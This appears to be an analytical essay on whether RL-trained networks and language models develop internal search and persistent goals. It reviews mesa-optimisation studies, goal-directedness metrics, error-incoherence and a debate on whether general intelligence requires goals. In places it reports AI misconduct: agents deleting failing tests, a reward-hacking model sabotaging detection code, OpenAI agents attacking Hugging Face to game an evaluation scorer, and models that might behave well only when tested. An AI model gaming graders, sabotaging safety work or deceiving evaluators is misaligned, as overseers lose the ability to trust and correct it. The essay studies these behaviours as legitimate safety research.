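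The experiments also leave the learned procedure's objective unclear. The network receives each reward as an input, as one more observation. If, after training, a faulty display showed 1 for every loss and 0 for every win, the counting policy would settle on the worse arm. A goal of making the display show 1 could explain this behaviour, but the rule for updating m would explain it just as well.

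### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Stronger evidence of optimisation inside a network comes from work on prediction. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest task, each item was a list of numbers s_t, and the next item was approximately W·s_t, with a different matrix W for each sequence. To predict well, a network therefore had to estimate W from the earlier items in the sequence. Other tasks hid part of the system from the network or used nonlinear rules.

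The team's hypothesis was that the transformer builds a small model of each sequence as it reads. Call the model's parameters Φ. A good Φ is one that makes the following loss small:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_(i+1) − Φ·s_i‖²

The sum covers the consecutive pairs seen so far. The loss is zero if multiplying each item by Φ gives exactly the next one.

For example, in the sequence 8, 4, 2, each item is half the one before. The network begins with Φ = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. The slope of L at zero is −(8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = −40, so Φ becomes 0.4 and the predicted next item is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Another step raises Φ to 0.48 and the prediction to 0.96. Further steps bring Φ and the prediction closer to their correct values, 0.5 and 1.

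A transformer can take such a step because of how its attention layers work. An attention layer combines information from earlier items, giving each a weight that depends on how well it matches the current item. In a simplified layer that uses these matches directly, the prediction can be

0.01 × [4 × (8 × 2) + 2 × (4 × 2)] = 0.8,

which is exactly the result of the first step. Each earlier item's successor contributes in proportion to the product of that earlier item and the current one. von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single simplified layer can always reproduce one gradient step in this way, if its input pairs each item with its predecessor.

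They then examined the trained networks. A one-layer network had learned the gradient step almost exactly, and its weights had the predicted structure. Networks with six simplified layers were harder to interpret, but the team could describe each attention head with 16 parameters instead of 3,200. These deeper networks seemed to combine gradient steps with a rescaling of the data that makes each step more effective.

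Standard transformers gave less direct evidence. Their first layer learned to combine neighbouring items, as the theory requires. Probes recovered the correct next item more accurately from later layers and after longer sequences, which fits a prediction that improves step by step. The error of a seven-layer network also closely followed that of seven steps of the proposed algorithm, even though the researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to match the network. These findings make the account plausible, but another procedure that refines its predictions from layer to layer might produce similar results.

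The team calls the learned procedure a mesa-optimiser. It does adjust something internal to reduce a loss, which is more than the bandit policy needs to do. But it fits the 2019 definition less well, because the attention layer moves Φ in the direction that lowers L without calculating L for several candidates and comparing them. The loss also describes what the calculation achieves, and the simplified layer need not store it as a separate quantity.

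Even if L counts as an internal objective, it ranks possible models only by how well they fit data that has already arrived, so it isn't a goal about the world. If the sequence consists of temperature readings from a room, the network can lower L by changing Φ, but its search doesn't include ways to make the room's temperature easier to predict, because it covers models and not actions. A planning agent could use such a model to predict the results of its actions, but it would still need a way to rank those results.

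These transformers also learned by minimising prediction error, not by RL. They show that gradient descent can build an optimisation procedure into a network's activity, but they are only indirect evidence that deep RL might do the same.

### Finding a goal in a hidden tree

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy-gradient training can teach a small transformer to do depth-first search. This method follows one branch of a tree to its end, returns to the last place with an untried option, and continues from there.

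The agent starts at the root of a tree that it can't see. Each branching node has k children, and one of the leaves (nodes without children) is the goal. When the agent reaches a node, it learns the node's identity and whether the node is a branching node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can then go up to the parent or down to a child of its choice. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Going up from the root, going down from a leaf, and repeating an action at the same node are illegal and end the episode immediately.

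The transformer receives the full history of the episode and has two attention heads, components that each retrieve different information from it. The history head finds earlier visits to the current node and lowers the scores of the children already tried there. The outcome head uses the node labels to raise the score for going up at a wrong leaf and lower it at a branching node.

Let q be the strength of the outcome head and h the strength of the history head. At a branching node where the agent has tried n children, the construction by Yang and colleagues gives roughly these scores: q/k for an untried child, q/k − h/n for a child already tried, and −q for going up. At a wrong leaf, going up scores q and going down scores −q/k. The probability of each move is proportional to e raised to its score. With two children per node, q = 10 and h = 60, the scores are:

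| Situation | Left child | Right child | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New branching node | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| Left child tried | −55 | 5 | −10 |
| Both children tried | −25 | −25 | −10 |
| Wrong leaf | −5 | −5 | 10 |

In every row, the moves that continue a depth-first search score at least 15 higher than the others, so the chance of a mistake is below one in a million.

In an example tree, the root has children A and B. A leads to leaves C and D, B leads to leaves E and F, and the goal is F. At the root, both children have the same score, and the agent happens to choose A. It then happens to choose D, which is a wrong leaf, so it goes back up to A. The history head suppresses D, so the agent tries C, which is also wrong, and returns to A. Both children of A now score −25, so the agent goes up, which scores −10 even though the outcome head penalises going up at branching nodes. Back at the root,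 the history head suppresses A and the agent chooses B. It tries E, returns to B and reaches F on its tenth move.

### From shallow trees to deeper ones

Training starts with all trainable weights at zero, which makes every move equally likely. In a tree with two children per node, this random policy reaches the goal about 37% of the time at depth 1 and about 14% at depth 2, and the rate keeps falling as trees get deeper. Shallow trees therefore provide rewards often enough for learning to begin.

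Yang and colleagues first train the network on trees of depth 1. It learns to leave wrong leaves and to avoid children it has already tried, and its success rate approaches 100%. It still does badly on deeper trees, where its success rate falls by about a factor of k for each extra level. The only branching node in a depth-1 tree is the root, where going up is always illegal, so the network has never had to leave an exhausted branch.

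In the example, if h were 20 instead of 60, the agent would still prefer an untried child to one it had tried. But once it had tried both children, each would score −5 and going up would score −10, so the agent would repeat a child and end the episode. The researchers correct this by training on depth-2 trees, which strengthens the history head, while keeping the other trainable weights fixed.

For an error rate ε chosen in advance, the resulting policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε on trees deeper than those it trained on. It also handles irregular trees, whose branches end at different depths, although it trained only on regular ones. The policy generalises because it uses only the current node's label and the actions already taken there, so the same rule applies at depth 2 and depth 10. Memorising routes through shallow trees would not work for deeper ones.

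This also proves that, in at least one case, a network can learn to search in gradual steps, which earlier arguments about reachability had left uncertain. The network earns reward in shallow trees for leaving a wrong leaf and for avoiding repeated moves, before it can search a deep tree.

Yang and colleagues also consider goals that are more likely to lie under some branches than others. If the left child of a depth-1 tree leads to the goal 70% of the time, trying it first takes 1.6 moves on average, against 2.4 for trying the right child first. Without discounting, both orders earn the same reward. Discounting makes later rewards worth less, so it favours the shorter search. With a discount of 0.9 per move, left-first is worth 0.943 and right-first 0.867. Yang and colleagues prove that the best policy under suitable discounting searches the more likely branches first. Their evidence that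 training finds this policy is experimental, and comes from trees with three children per node and depths of up to three.

### How far the proof reaches

The network in the proof is much simpler than a practical transformer. The researchers set most of the attention weights to zero by hand, so that the history head can compare only node identities and the outcome head can compare only labels. Training still has to find the remaining weights, but the design already determines which information each head compares. The Sokoban network had a much less tailored design and developed its planning structures from random weights.

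The curriculum also helps, since the researchers decide when to move to deeper trees and which weights to keep fixed. The proof also sets the maximum depth, L, in advance. Its bound on the length of the second training stage grows in proportion to k^L, where k is the number of children per node, so with three children, each additional level triples the bound. In simulations with three children per node, the team trained for about 50,000 steps and tested on trees up to depth 4. The results broadly agreed with the theory. To speed up learning, these simulations also trained some weights that the proof keeps fixed in the second stage.

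The rule about illegal moves matters even more, because once the agent has gone up from A to the root, it can't choose A again. If it leaves while one of A's leaves is untried, it can never reach that leaf. Any policy that is certain to find the goal must therefore finish each branch before leaving it, which is depth-first search. The agent can choose only the order of the branches. The theorem shows that RL can find a search procedure when the task requires one, but gives little indication of how often it would do so where heuristics also earn high reward.

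The search also takes place through actions in the environment. The agent discovers that D is wrong by going there, which works because it can come back. In Sokoban, a bad push may be irreversible, so a policy that explored this way would often fail. A network there has to reject bad routes before acting on them. The hidden tree could instead represent lines of reasoning that a language model writes out, since the model can abandon a line and lose only the time spent on it.

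The policy is still a clear case of learned search, because it generates options, remembers which have failed and moves on to others. It is not a mesa-optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it has no internal objective by which it scores the leaves. The environment signals when the agent has reached the goal and ends the episode. In the construction, the weights that would respond to the goal label are all zero, because the agent never has to act after seeing it. If the experimenters moved that label to a different leaf, the network would search for that leaf equally well with the same weights.

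## What RL-trained language models show about goals

A language model that reasons in writing can search through ideas much as the transformer in Yang and colleagues' proof searched a hidden tree. RL on tasks with checkable answers encourages this kind of search, even if nobody shows the model how to do it. These models are also far more general than a Sokoban network, so they are a natural place to look for lasting goals as well as search.

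### Search in written reasoning

Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 391. The training program has it write eight attempts and checks each answer by multiplying, giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In six attempts, the model guesses a pair such as 19 and 21 and stops. In the other two, it divides 391 by one prime number after another, notes that 7, 11 and 13 leave remainders, and finds that 17 × 23 works. The average reward is 0.25. The update subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so it weights every piece of text in the two successful attempts by +0.75 and every piece in the six failures by −0.25.

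Remembering 17 and 23 is of little use because the next task will involve a different number. But in successful attempts at many tasks, the model proposes an answer, checks it, and tries another if the check fails, so training strengthens that pattern. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which backtracking and error correction arose during RL training.

This is learned search in the sense used here, because the model generates options and compares them with a requirement, which comes from the prompt. If the next user asks for two numbers that add up to 391 and differ by 5, the model can propose and check candidates for that instead. Like the tic-tac-toe player that reads the rules before each game, it needs no objective that lasts beyond the answer.

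The written candidates may not reveal how the model reached its answer. It might recognise 391 at once and write out the divisions only because such text tended to come before correct answers in training. An experimenter could test this by inserting a false line that says 17 leaves a remainder. A model that relies on its written search should move on to 19, while one that already has the answer would probably still give 17 and 23. Some of the search may also be of little use, as Hägele and colleagues cite another team's finding that deleting failed branches from a model's reasoning improved its accuracy.

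### Habits, task goals and persistent objectives

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes a test that keeps failing. It might be acting on a learned habit, because deleting tests earned reward in training. It might have taken its goal from the task, by reading "pass its tests" literally. Or it might have a persistent internal objective, such as getting high scores, that it brings to every task. All three explanations predict the deletion, but they make different predictions about other situations:

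| Change to the situation | Learned habit | Goal taken from the task | Persistent objective of high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user forbids any change to the tests | Often deletes them anyway | Leaves them alone | Leaves them alone if it expects a penalty |
| The grader has an unfamiliar fault | Misses the fault | Exploits it only if the instructions seem to allow this | Looks for the fault and exploits it |
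| The agent learns that nobody will score the work | Deletes tests as before | Still does what the user asked | Makes less effort, or looks for another score |
| The user sets an unrelated task | Shows no sign of the habit | Adopts the new goal | Looks for ways to raise the score there too |

These are only tendencies, because a habit can be broad, a model with a persistent objective can hide that objective, and a real model could combine all three. But only a persistent objective would give a model the same aim with every user.

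### Systematic and scattered errors

If a model had a persistent objective that conflicted with its tasks, one might expect its failures to follow a pattern. Hägele and colleagues measured how far they do. They put the same question to a model many times and compared the answers. If the answers all miss the target in the same way, the error is bias, and if they scatter, it is variance. For numerical answers, error means the average squared distance from the target, which splits exactly into two parts:

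Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias² is the squared distance from the average answer to the target, and variance is the average squared distance from each answer to that average. For a set of questions, the team defines

Error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

At 0, the model makes the same errors every time, and at 1 its errors have no consistent direction. For multiple-choice questions, the team treats an answer as a list of probabilities, and its main measure replaces squared distance with KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The squared-distance version showed similar patterns.

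In summer 2025, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which reason before they answer. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about an AI system's own attitudes, such as its willingness to accept changes to its training. The team generally collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, it put ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each. For software, it recorded which tests each repair passed and compared the results with passing every test.

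Longer reasoning was associated with higher error-incoherence in every setting. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the team also compared the longer and shorter halves of the answers to each question. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but was about as accurate. Allowing a model more reasoning, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more predictably, because the average of E independent answers has 1/E of the variance of a single answer.

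Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. They compare this to training a model to implement a mesa-optimiser. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. But the transformers learned by copying recorded steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether RL would produce a mesa-optimiser.

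Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't reflect any stable goal. They expect such failures to resemble industrial accidents.

### From scattered errors to missing goals

An invented example shows why error-incoherence is hard to interpret:

| | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
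| Weaker model | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Stronger model | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.875 |

The stronger model's answers have less than a quarter of the weaker model's variance. It still scores as more incoherent because its squared bias has fallen even further, to a tenth of the weaker model's. The stronger model is both more accurate and more consistent, so higher error-incoherence can go with steadier pursuit of the task.

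The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) makes this objection with a more extreme case, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but the critic sees no reason to rule out that it would coherently pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. One of the paper's authors replied that this would still be a much better position to be in. The author argued that if such a model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, the goal would not be consistent between copies of the model or over time.

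That reply treats scattered answers as a sign of scattered goals, but a model can give scattered answers in pursuit of one goal, or consistent answers with no goal. Suppose a model aims to fail a test with four options per question, and each time picks one of the three wrong answers at random. Its aim never changes, but by the squared-distance formula its squared bias is 4/3 and its variance is 2/3, so its error-incoherence is one third. A broken model that answers B to every question has no aim, and its error-incoherence is 0.

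A hidden objective might also not show up in a model's errors. The critic complained that the paper more or less assumes that models don't deceive their developers. The author answered that deception would show up as bias, because a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. This is right if the test gives the model an opportunity and a reason to bring about that outcome. But a model that behaved well whenever it was tested would make only ordinary mistakes in the test.

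Critics also questioned what the individual experiments show. The small transformers that imitated an optimiser had high bias because they lacked ability, so the fall in bias with size is weak evidence about whether larger models pursue the right goal. The questions themselves might explain why answers varied more after longer reasoning. On many questions, a short plausible argument may exist for only one or two options, while a longer argument could support almost any of them. Longer reasoning would then make any model's answers vary more.

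Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. One of them said the study measured something like "cross-sample error-consistency", which is only one aspect of coherence. In their revised blog post, they call the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence inconsistent, and say their most robust finding is that variance dominates on long tasks.

That finding fits both a model that takes its goal from the task but sometimes fails to pursue it consistently and a collection of conflicting habits. It is weak evidence for or against a persistent objective such as survival, because such an objective would give a model no reason to get a chemistry question wrong. The questions about an AI system's attitudes are more relevant. When the team asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, the model switched between the two possible answers on almost every sample. The team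 chose this example for its high variance, so it isn't typical. The result is some evidence that no persistent objective controls how the model answers that question, but weaker evidence about how it would act.

A better experiment would put a suspected objective in conflict with the instructions and measure outcomes instead of answers. An agent that raised its score with a different trick in each of 30 runs would have a consistent aim even though its actions varied.

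### Effort towards a given goal

A more direct approach is to give a model a goal and measure how well it pursues that goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes calling a policy goal-directed if it is close to the best possible policy for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few situations, and tests the idea in toy environments. However, under a definition based on performance, a weak model that uses most of its ability can look less goal-directed than a strong model that uses little of its ability.

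Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random).

Here R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_full is the result the model would get if it fully used its relevant abilities. A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it doesn't solve the task.

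To estimate R_full, the team broke tasks with toy blocks into parts. In one task, the model is given several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but a reading is typically off by 10% of the height. Averaging four readings of a 10 cm block cuts the typical error from 1 cm to 0.5 cm. The team first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it measured every block that accurately. Suppose random choices give an average of 15 cm, the simulation gives 16.8 cm, and the model's real towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

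Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted this task and three others, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, to build those towers despite random disruptions and distracting text, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once.

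Text length does not fully explain this. The Gemini models generally did better when the team led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to organise the steps themselves. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also helped, but it still performed far below what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks, which the team takes as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model that depends little on the task.

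If the goal in the prompt had fully controlled these models, they would have measured as carefully for the tower as for the estimate. Either a learned habit of giving short answers or a background objective of finishing quickly could explain the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to do both. An experiment could separate these explanations by requiring a long written justification for every block the model measured only once. A model with a habit of taking one reading would still take one, whereas a model that aimed to finish quickly would take a second reading to avoid the writing.

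The formula also measures only pursuit of the goal given in the prompt, so a model with a low score might be strongly pursuing a different goal. The team left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's responses. The results are therefore less informative about the models that developers have since trained with large amounts of RL.

### A maze with a useless key

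Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model that does reason first, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a complete text map of a maze, and it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is evidence against the model relying on stored responses to particular layouts.

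The team then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the team removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few wasteful moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while an agent indifferent to the key would do so in about half.

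The successful runs with the door fit a goal taken from the task, since the model did whatever the new layout required. Its occasional attraction to the useless key suggests that something else also influences it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. It is unlikely to have an objective of collecting keys that outweighs the task, because it usually left the key alone when the door was missing. A weak habit triggered by the word "key" is more plausible. Researchers could test this by calling the object a pebble in the prompt. If the attraction disappeared, it would depend on the word, but if it remained, the model might have a more general tendency to collect objects.

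Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were rough, with about 70% of squares correct, but they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map.

If the model really uses such a map, its scattered errors don't necessarily mean it lacks a goal, because it could aim consistently for the goal square and still take wrong turns when the map is inaccurate. One weakness in the evidence that it uses a map is that two of the four moves in an open grid are often equally good, so a wrong move can easily match a slightly inaccurate map by luck. In the densest mazes, which have no alternative routes, the figure was only 37.4%.

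Other probes tested whether the model's activity encoded a plan. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time from its activity before reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from its activity afterwards. For longer plans, the activity before reasoning was slightly more predictive. A probe using it predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The model therefore encodes something about its route in advance, though the probes recovered far less than similar probes did from the Sokoban network.

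The evidence from intervention is also much weaker than for Sokoban. When the team replaced activity in a single layer with activity from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the team altered every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. It is unclear whether the map and plan that the probes detect are the ones that guide the model's moves.

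### Reward hacking

A model has little to gain from ignoring the intended goal in maze and block tasks, but it often has more to gain in graded programming tasks. There it can earn reward by exploiting a fault in the grading instead of doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. For example, an agent might delete a failing test.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined what else a model learns when RL rewards cheating. They trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then used RL to train it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests where cheating at code would gain nothing. For example, when asked to work on code for research into detecting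 reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

RL had never rewarded the sabotage, so a narrow habit of cheating at programming tasks can't explain it. The model didn't get the goal of sabotage from the task either, because the task called for working code. The result therefore looks like evidence for a persistent objective, perhaps one hostile to the model's developers.

Another experiment makes that interpretation less certain. The team told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated at almost every opportunity, but its misbehaviour in other tests was 75–90% lower. The rewarded actions were much the same in both versions, so the difference must come from how the instructions changed the meaning of those actions. The model may learn to act like a rule-breaker when cheating goes against its instructions, but not when it has permission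 to cheat and is only following instructions.

A general disposition to break rules is broader than a habit, but it need not be an objective that the model plans to achieve. To tell a disposition from an objective, researchers could give the model several unrelated opportunities for misconduct, only some of which would advance a particular outcome. A model with that outcome as a persistent objective should favour misconduct that advances it and behave well when misconduct would get in the way, whereas a model with only a general disposition should break rules about equally often in either case.

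### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR after a total of six days at OpenAI, reports that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the correct answers. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes how the agents worked together for several days to get the scorer to accept solutions that cheated.

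This is some of the most relevant evidence so far on whether RL-trained models seek reward, which Turner and his critics had argued about mostly from theory. A fixed response to familiar graders doesn't explain the behaviour well, because the agents kept trying for days and had to work out how an unfamiliar scorer operated. A broader habit of investigating the grader whenever a task is hard could still explain it, because RL would have rewarded that habit if many training tasks had faulty graders.

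The agents' behaviour is also consistent with a goal taken from the task. An agent's task in an evaluation is to produce solutions that the scorer will accept, and these agents may have pursued that goal while disregarding the limits on how to do it. If so, they would not have aimed for high scores once the evaluation was over. Agents with a persistent objective of scoring highly would have acted in much the same way during the evaluation, so the observed agents' focus on the scorer can't show which explanation is right.

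The transcripts are also imperfect evidence. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a second-hand summary on a company blog, reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Even in a genuine transcript, the reasons an agent gives may differ from what caused its actions.

METR has since set out what a fuller investigation of such incidents should cover. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it asks, among other things, whether investigators can trace the misbehaviour to particular RL runs that reinforced it. If a model trained without those runs did not misbehave in this way, RL would be the likely source. That result would not show whether RL had produced a habit or an objective, since the same runs could produce either.

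Interventions on the finished model would be more informative. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilise them. With agents like OpenAI's, researchers could interrupt a long task in a secure simulation, remove every mention of a score from the agent's text, and give it unrelated work that nobody will grade. If the agent did the new work, its earlier goal probably came from the task. If it started looking for a scorer, researchers could require it to give up other rewards to keep looking, and vary how the scorer worked. Habit would not easily explain an agent that gave up those rewards and changed its methods to suit each version of the scorer.

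## The arguments that general intelligence requires goals

Experiments on today's language models may show which goals they have, but not whether a more capable system could work without them. People who believe that general intelligence requires goals argue mainly from what it takes to solve problems and choose consistently. They also point to humans and animals as evidence.

The strength of the claim that general intelligence requires goals depends on the scope of those goals. A goal may be local to one task, like those that language models take from a prompt, or stable across tasks. A long-term goal concerns outcomes far in the future, but it can still be local to one task, such as running an airline for twenty years.

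### The argument from planning

The argument from planning concerns problems that a system has not met before:

1. Stored answers are not enough to solve hard, unfamiliar problems.
2. To solve them, a system has to generate possible plans, predict their outcomes and select a plan by its predicted outcome.
3. A system that does this across many domains has goal-directed structure.
4. A generally intelligent system can solve hard, unfamiliar problems in many domains, so it has goal-directed structure.

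One puzzle is to cut a hole in an ordinary sheet of paper and climb through it. People who haven't seen it before have no stored answer, so they imagine a cut, see that the hole would be too small, and imagine another. One solution is to fold the sheet in half and make many cuts, alternately from the fold and from the opposite edge, stopping each one short of the other side. Cutting along the fold, except at its two ends, then lets the sheet open into a long, thin loop.

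Some alignment researchers call this process the thinking loop. An actor proposes a plan, a model predicts what the plan would lead to, and a critic judges that result. If the result is poor, the actor revises the plan or proposes another. These roles need not belong to separate components. The loop still relies heavily on habits to suggest which plans are worth trying, but habits can fail when a situation only looks familiar. For example, someone driving to the doctor along their usual road to work may miss the turning out of habit.

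Premise 1 is most convincing for long plans. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10^20 possible plans, far too many to store. A system that searches couldn't try them all either, so it needs rules of thumb to narrow the options. Rules that suit many problems can replace a good deal of search, as they did for the families of similar mazes, but nobody knows how much. The premise is most likely to hold for problems that have little in common with earlier ones.

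Premise 2 is too narrow, because a system can sometimes calculate the right action without comparing options. If turning a dial to x produces an output of 3x, and the system needs an output of 12, it can divide by 3 and turn the dial to 4. This works only where the system can calculate backwards from the result to the action, and nobody can do that for a cure for cancer. The exception hardly weakens the case for goal-directedness, though. Knowing that the system needs an output of 12 lets us predict what it will do with a dial of a different strength, even though it never searches. Premise 2 therefore matters more to the claim that general intelligence requires learned search than to the claim that it requires goals.

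### Keeping to a target over a long task

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, links the ability to do long tasks with wanting. He uses "wanting" to mean a pattern of behaviour in which a system keeps returning to some target whatever obstacles it meets.

General intelligence and goal-directedness might go together because long tasks rarely go entirely to plan. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each has a 5% chance of going wrong in a way the plan did not allow for. A fixed plan would succeed about 0.6% of the time. A system that usually succeeds must deal with about five surprises per attempt, each time finding another way to the same result. The environment can sometimes show what remains to be done, as the test results did for the coding agent that fixed one error at a time. When the obstacles are new and nothing outside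 the system shows this, the system has to keep track of the target itself.

This is a good argument for goals that last as long as the task. A system that takes a year to build a factory must keep that goal for a year, so its goal is long-term even though somebody else supplied it. During that year, the system might treat an order to stop as an obstacle, and so cause some of the trouble that people associate with lasting goals. The argument doesn't imply that the system would continue to pursue the goal of building factories after it had finished this one.

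### From selecting plans to having goals

Premise 3 contains the disputed step. A planner chooses the plan p with the highest G(M(p)), where M(p) is the plan's predicted outcome and G is the measure that scores outcomes. Premises 1 and 2 imply that a planner needs some G for each problem, but not that it needs the same G every time. A system that takes G from its instructions, like the tic-tac-toe player that reads the rules, can use the same planning ability for opposite purposes.

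"Goal-directed structure" in premise 3 could mean that a system can pursue whatever goal it is given, or that it has a goal of its own. The premise is nearly true by definition in the first, weaker sense, but it needs a further argument in the second.

Shah once gave Google Maps as an example of a system that plans without goals of its own, since it finds a route to any destination without trying to get anywhere itself. A critic answered that Google Maps works within a model that its programmers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world. The critic argued that any good model of the world implies that resources and influence help with almost every goal. That may be so, but knowing that resources are useful for most goals doesn't give a system a goal. Once it has one, even for a single task, the critic's point applies.

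The best-known dispute over this step began with a 2021 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the alignment researcher Richard Ngo. Shah wrote a summary of the debate, which he and Yudkowsky discussed that November. According to the summary, Yudkowsky argued that any plan powerful enough to change the world would have to come from forecasting events, looking for obstacles and searching for ways around them. The summary described the deep learning systems of the time as long lists of shallow heuristics, which would probably not be enough. Yudkowsky asked Shah not to call this his main argument, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions.

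According to Shah's summary, one of Ngo's replies was that people might build a general system that only states plans for a goal they specify and doesn't carry them out. Another was that a system might plan towards ends that concern the plans themselves, such as deferring to a human user. Ngo amended this second reply to describe a system whose primary aim is to produce plans with certain properties, not only properties about outcomes in the world. He also said he would not call a system that only answers questions "narrow". He was therefore proposing a general system that has an aim but fulfils it when it hands over a plan.

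Yudkowsky answered that preventing the system from carrying out its plans is no significant improvement if the plans are meant to be powerful enough, in human hands, to save the world. If the plans were so weak that carrying them out had no great consequences, he argued, the system would make no more strategic difference than a rock. He also rejected as confused a phrase in Shah's summary about danger without an "agent" that specifically wanted the goal, and preferred to discuss the matter without the word "agent".

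Yudkowsky's main example was a plan to build molecular machines. The plan might consist of megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and no human could check what they would all do. A hint that helps a mathematician prove a theorem is much safer but much less powerful. Yudkowsky suspected that optimists think of something like the machines when asked how powerful their proposed system is, and something like the hint when asked how safe it is.

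This is a serious objection to relying on such systems for safety, but it doesn't supply the missing step in premise 3. A plan that nobody can check may be disastrous whether or not the system that produced it has lasting goals. If Yudkowsky is right, a general system without goals of its own could still be dangerous, but it doesn't follow that no such system can exist.

Shah strongly agreed that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences. He was more hopeful because a harmful plan that people have to carry out must be complicated enough that they don't notice where it leads. He also expected heuristics to deepen gradually until they amounted to reasoning about consequences, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. METR's time horizons have since grown fairly steadily, which fits Shah's expectation a little better. But performance could grow steadily even if the way systems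 produce it changed suddenly.

Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's idea of "consequentialism", meaning reasoning that selects actions by their consequences, was precise enough to make predictions. He asked for successful advance predictions to help him tell whether it was a well-defined abstraction or an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky replied that the idea is more like probability theory or calculus than like Newton's theory of gravity, which predicted new facts. He thought we should ask how we know that a real system comes close to the abstraction. That fairly describes a mathematical tool, but it doesn't establish premise 3. Calculus applies to the planets because certain equations describe their motion. Someone would similarly have to show that generally intelligent systems keep the same G from one task to the next.

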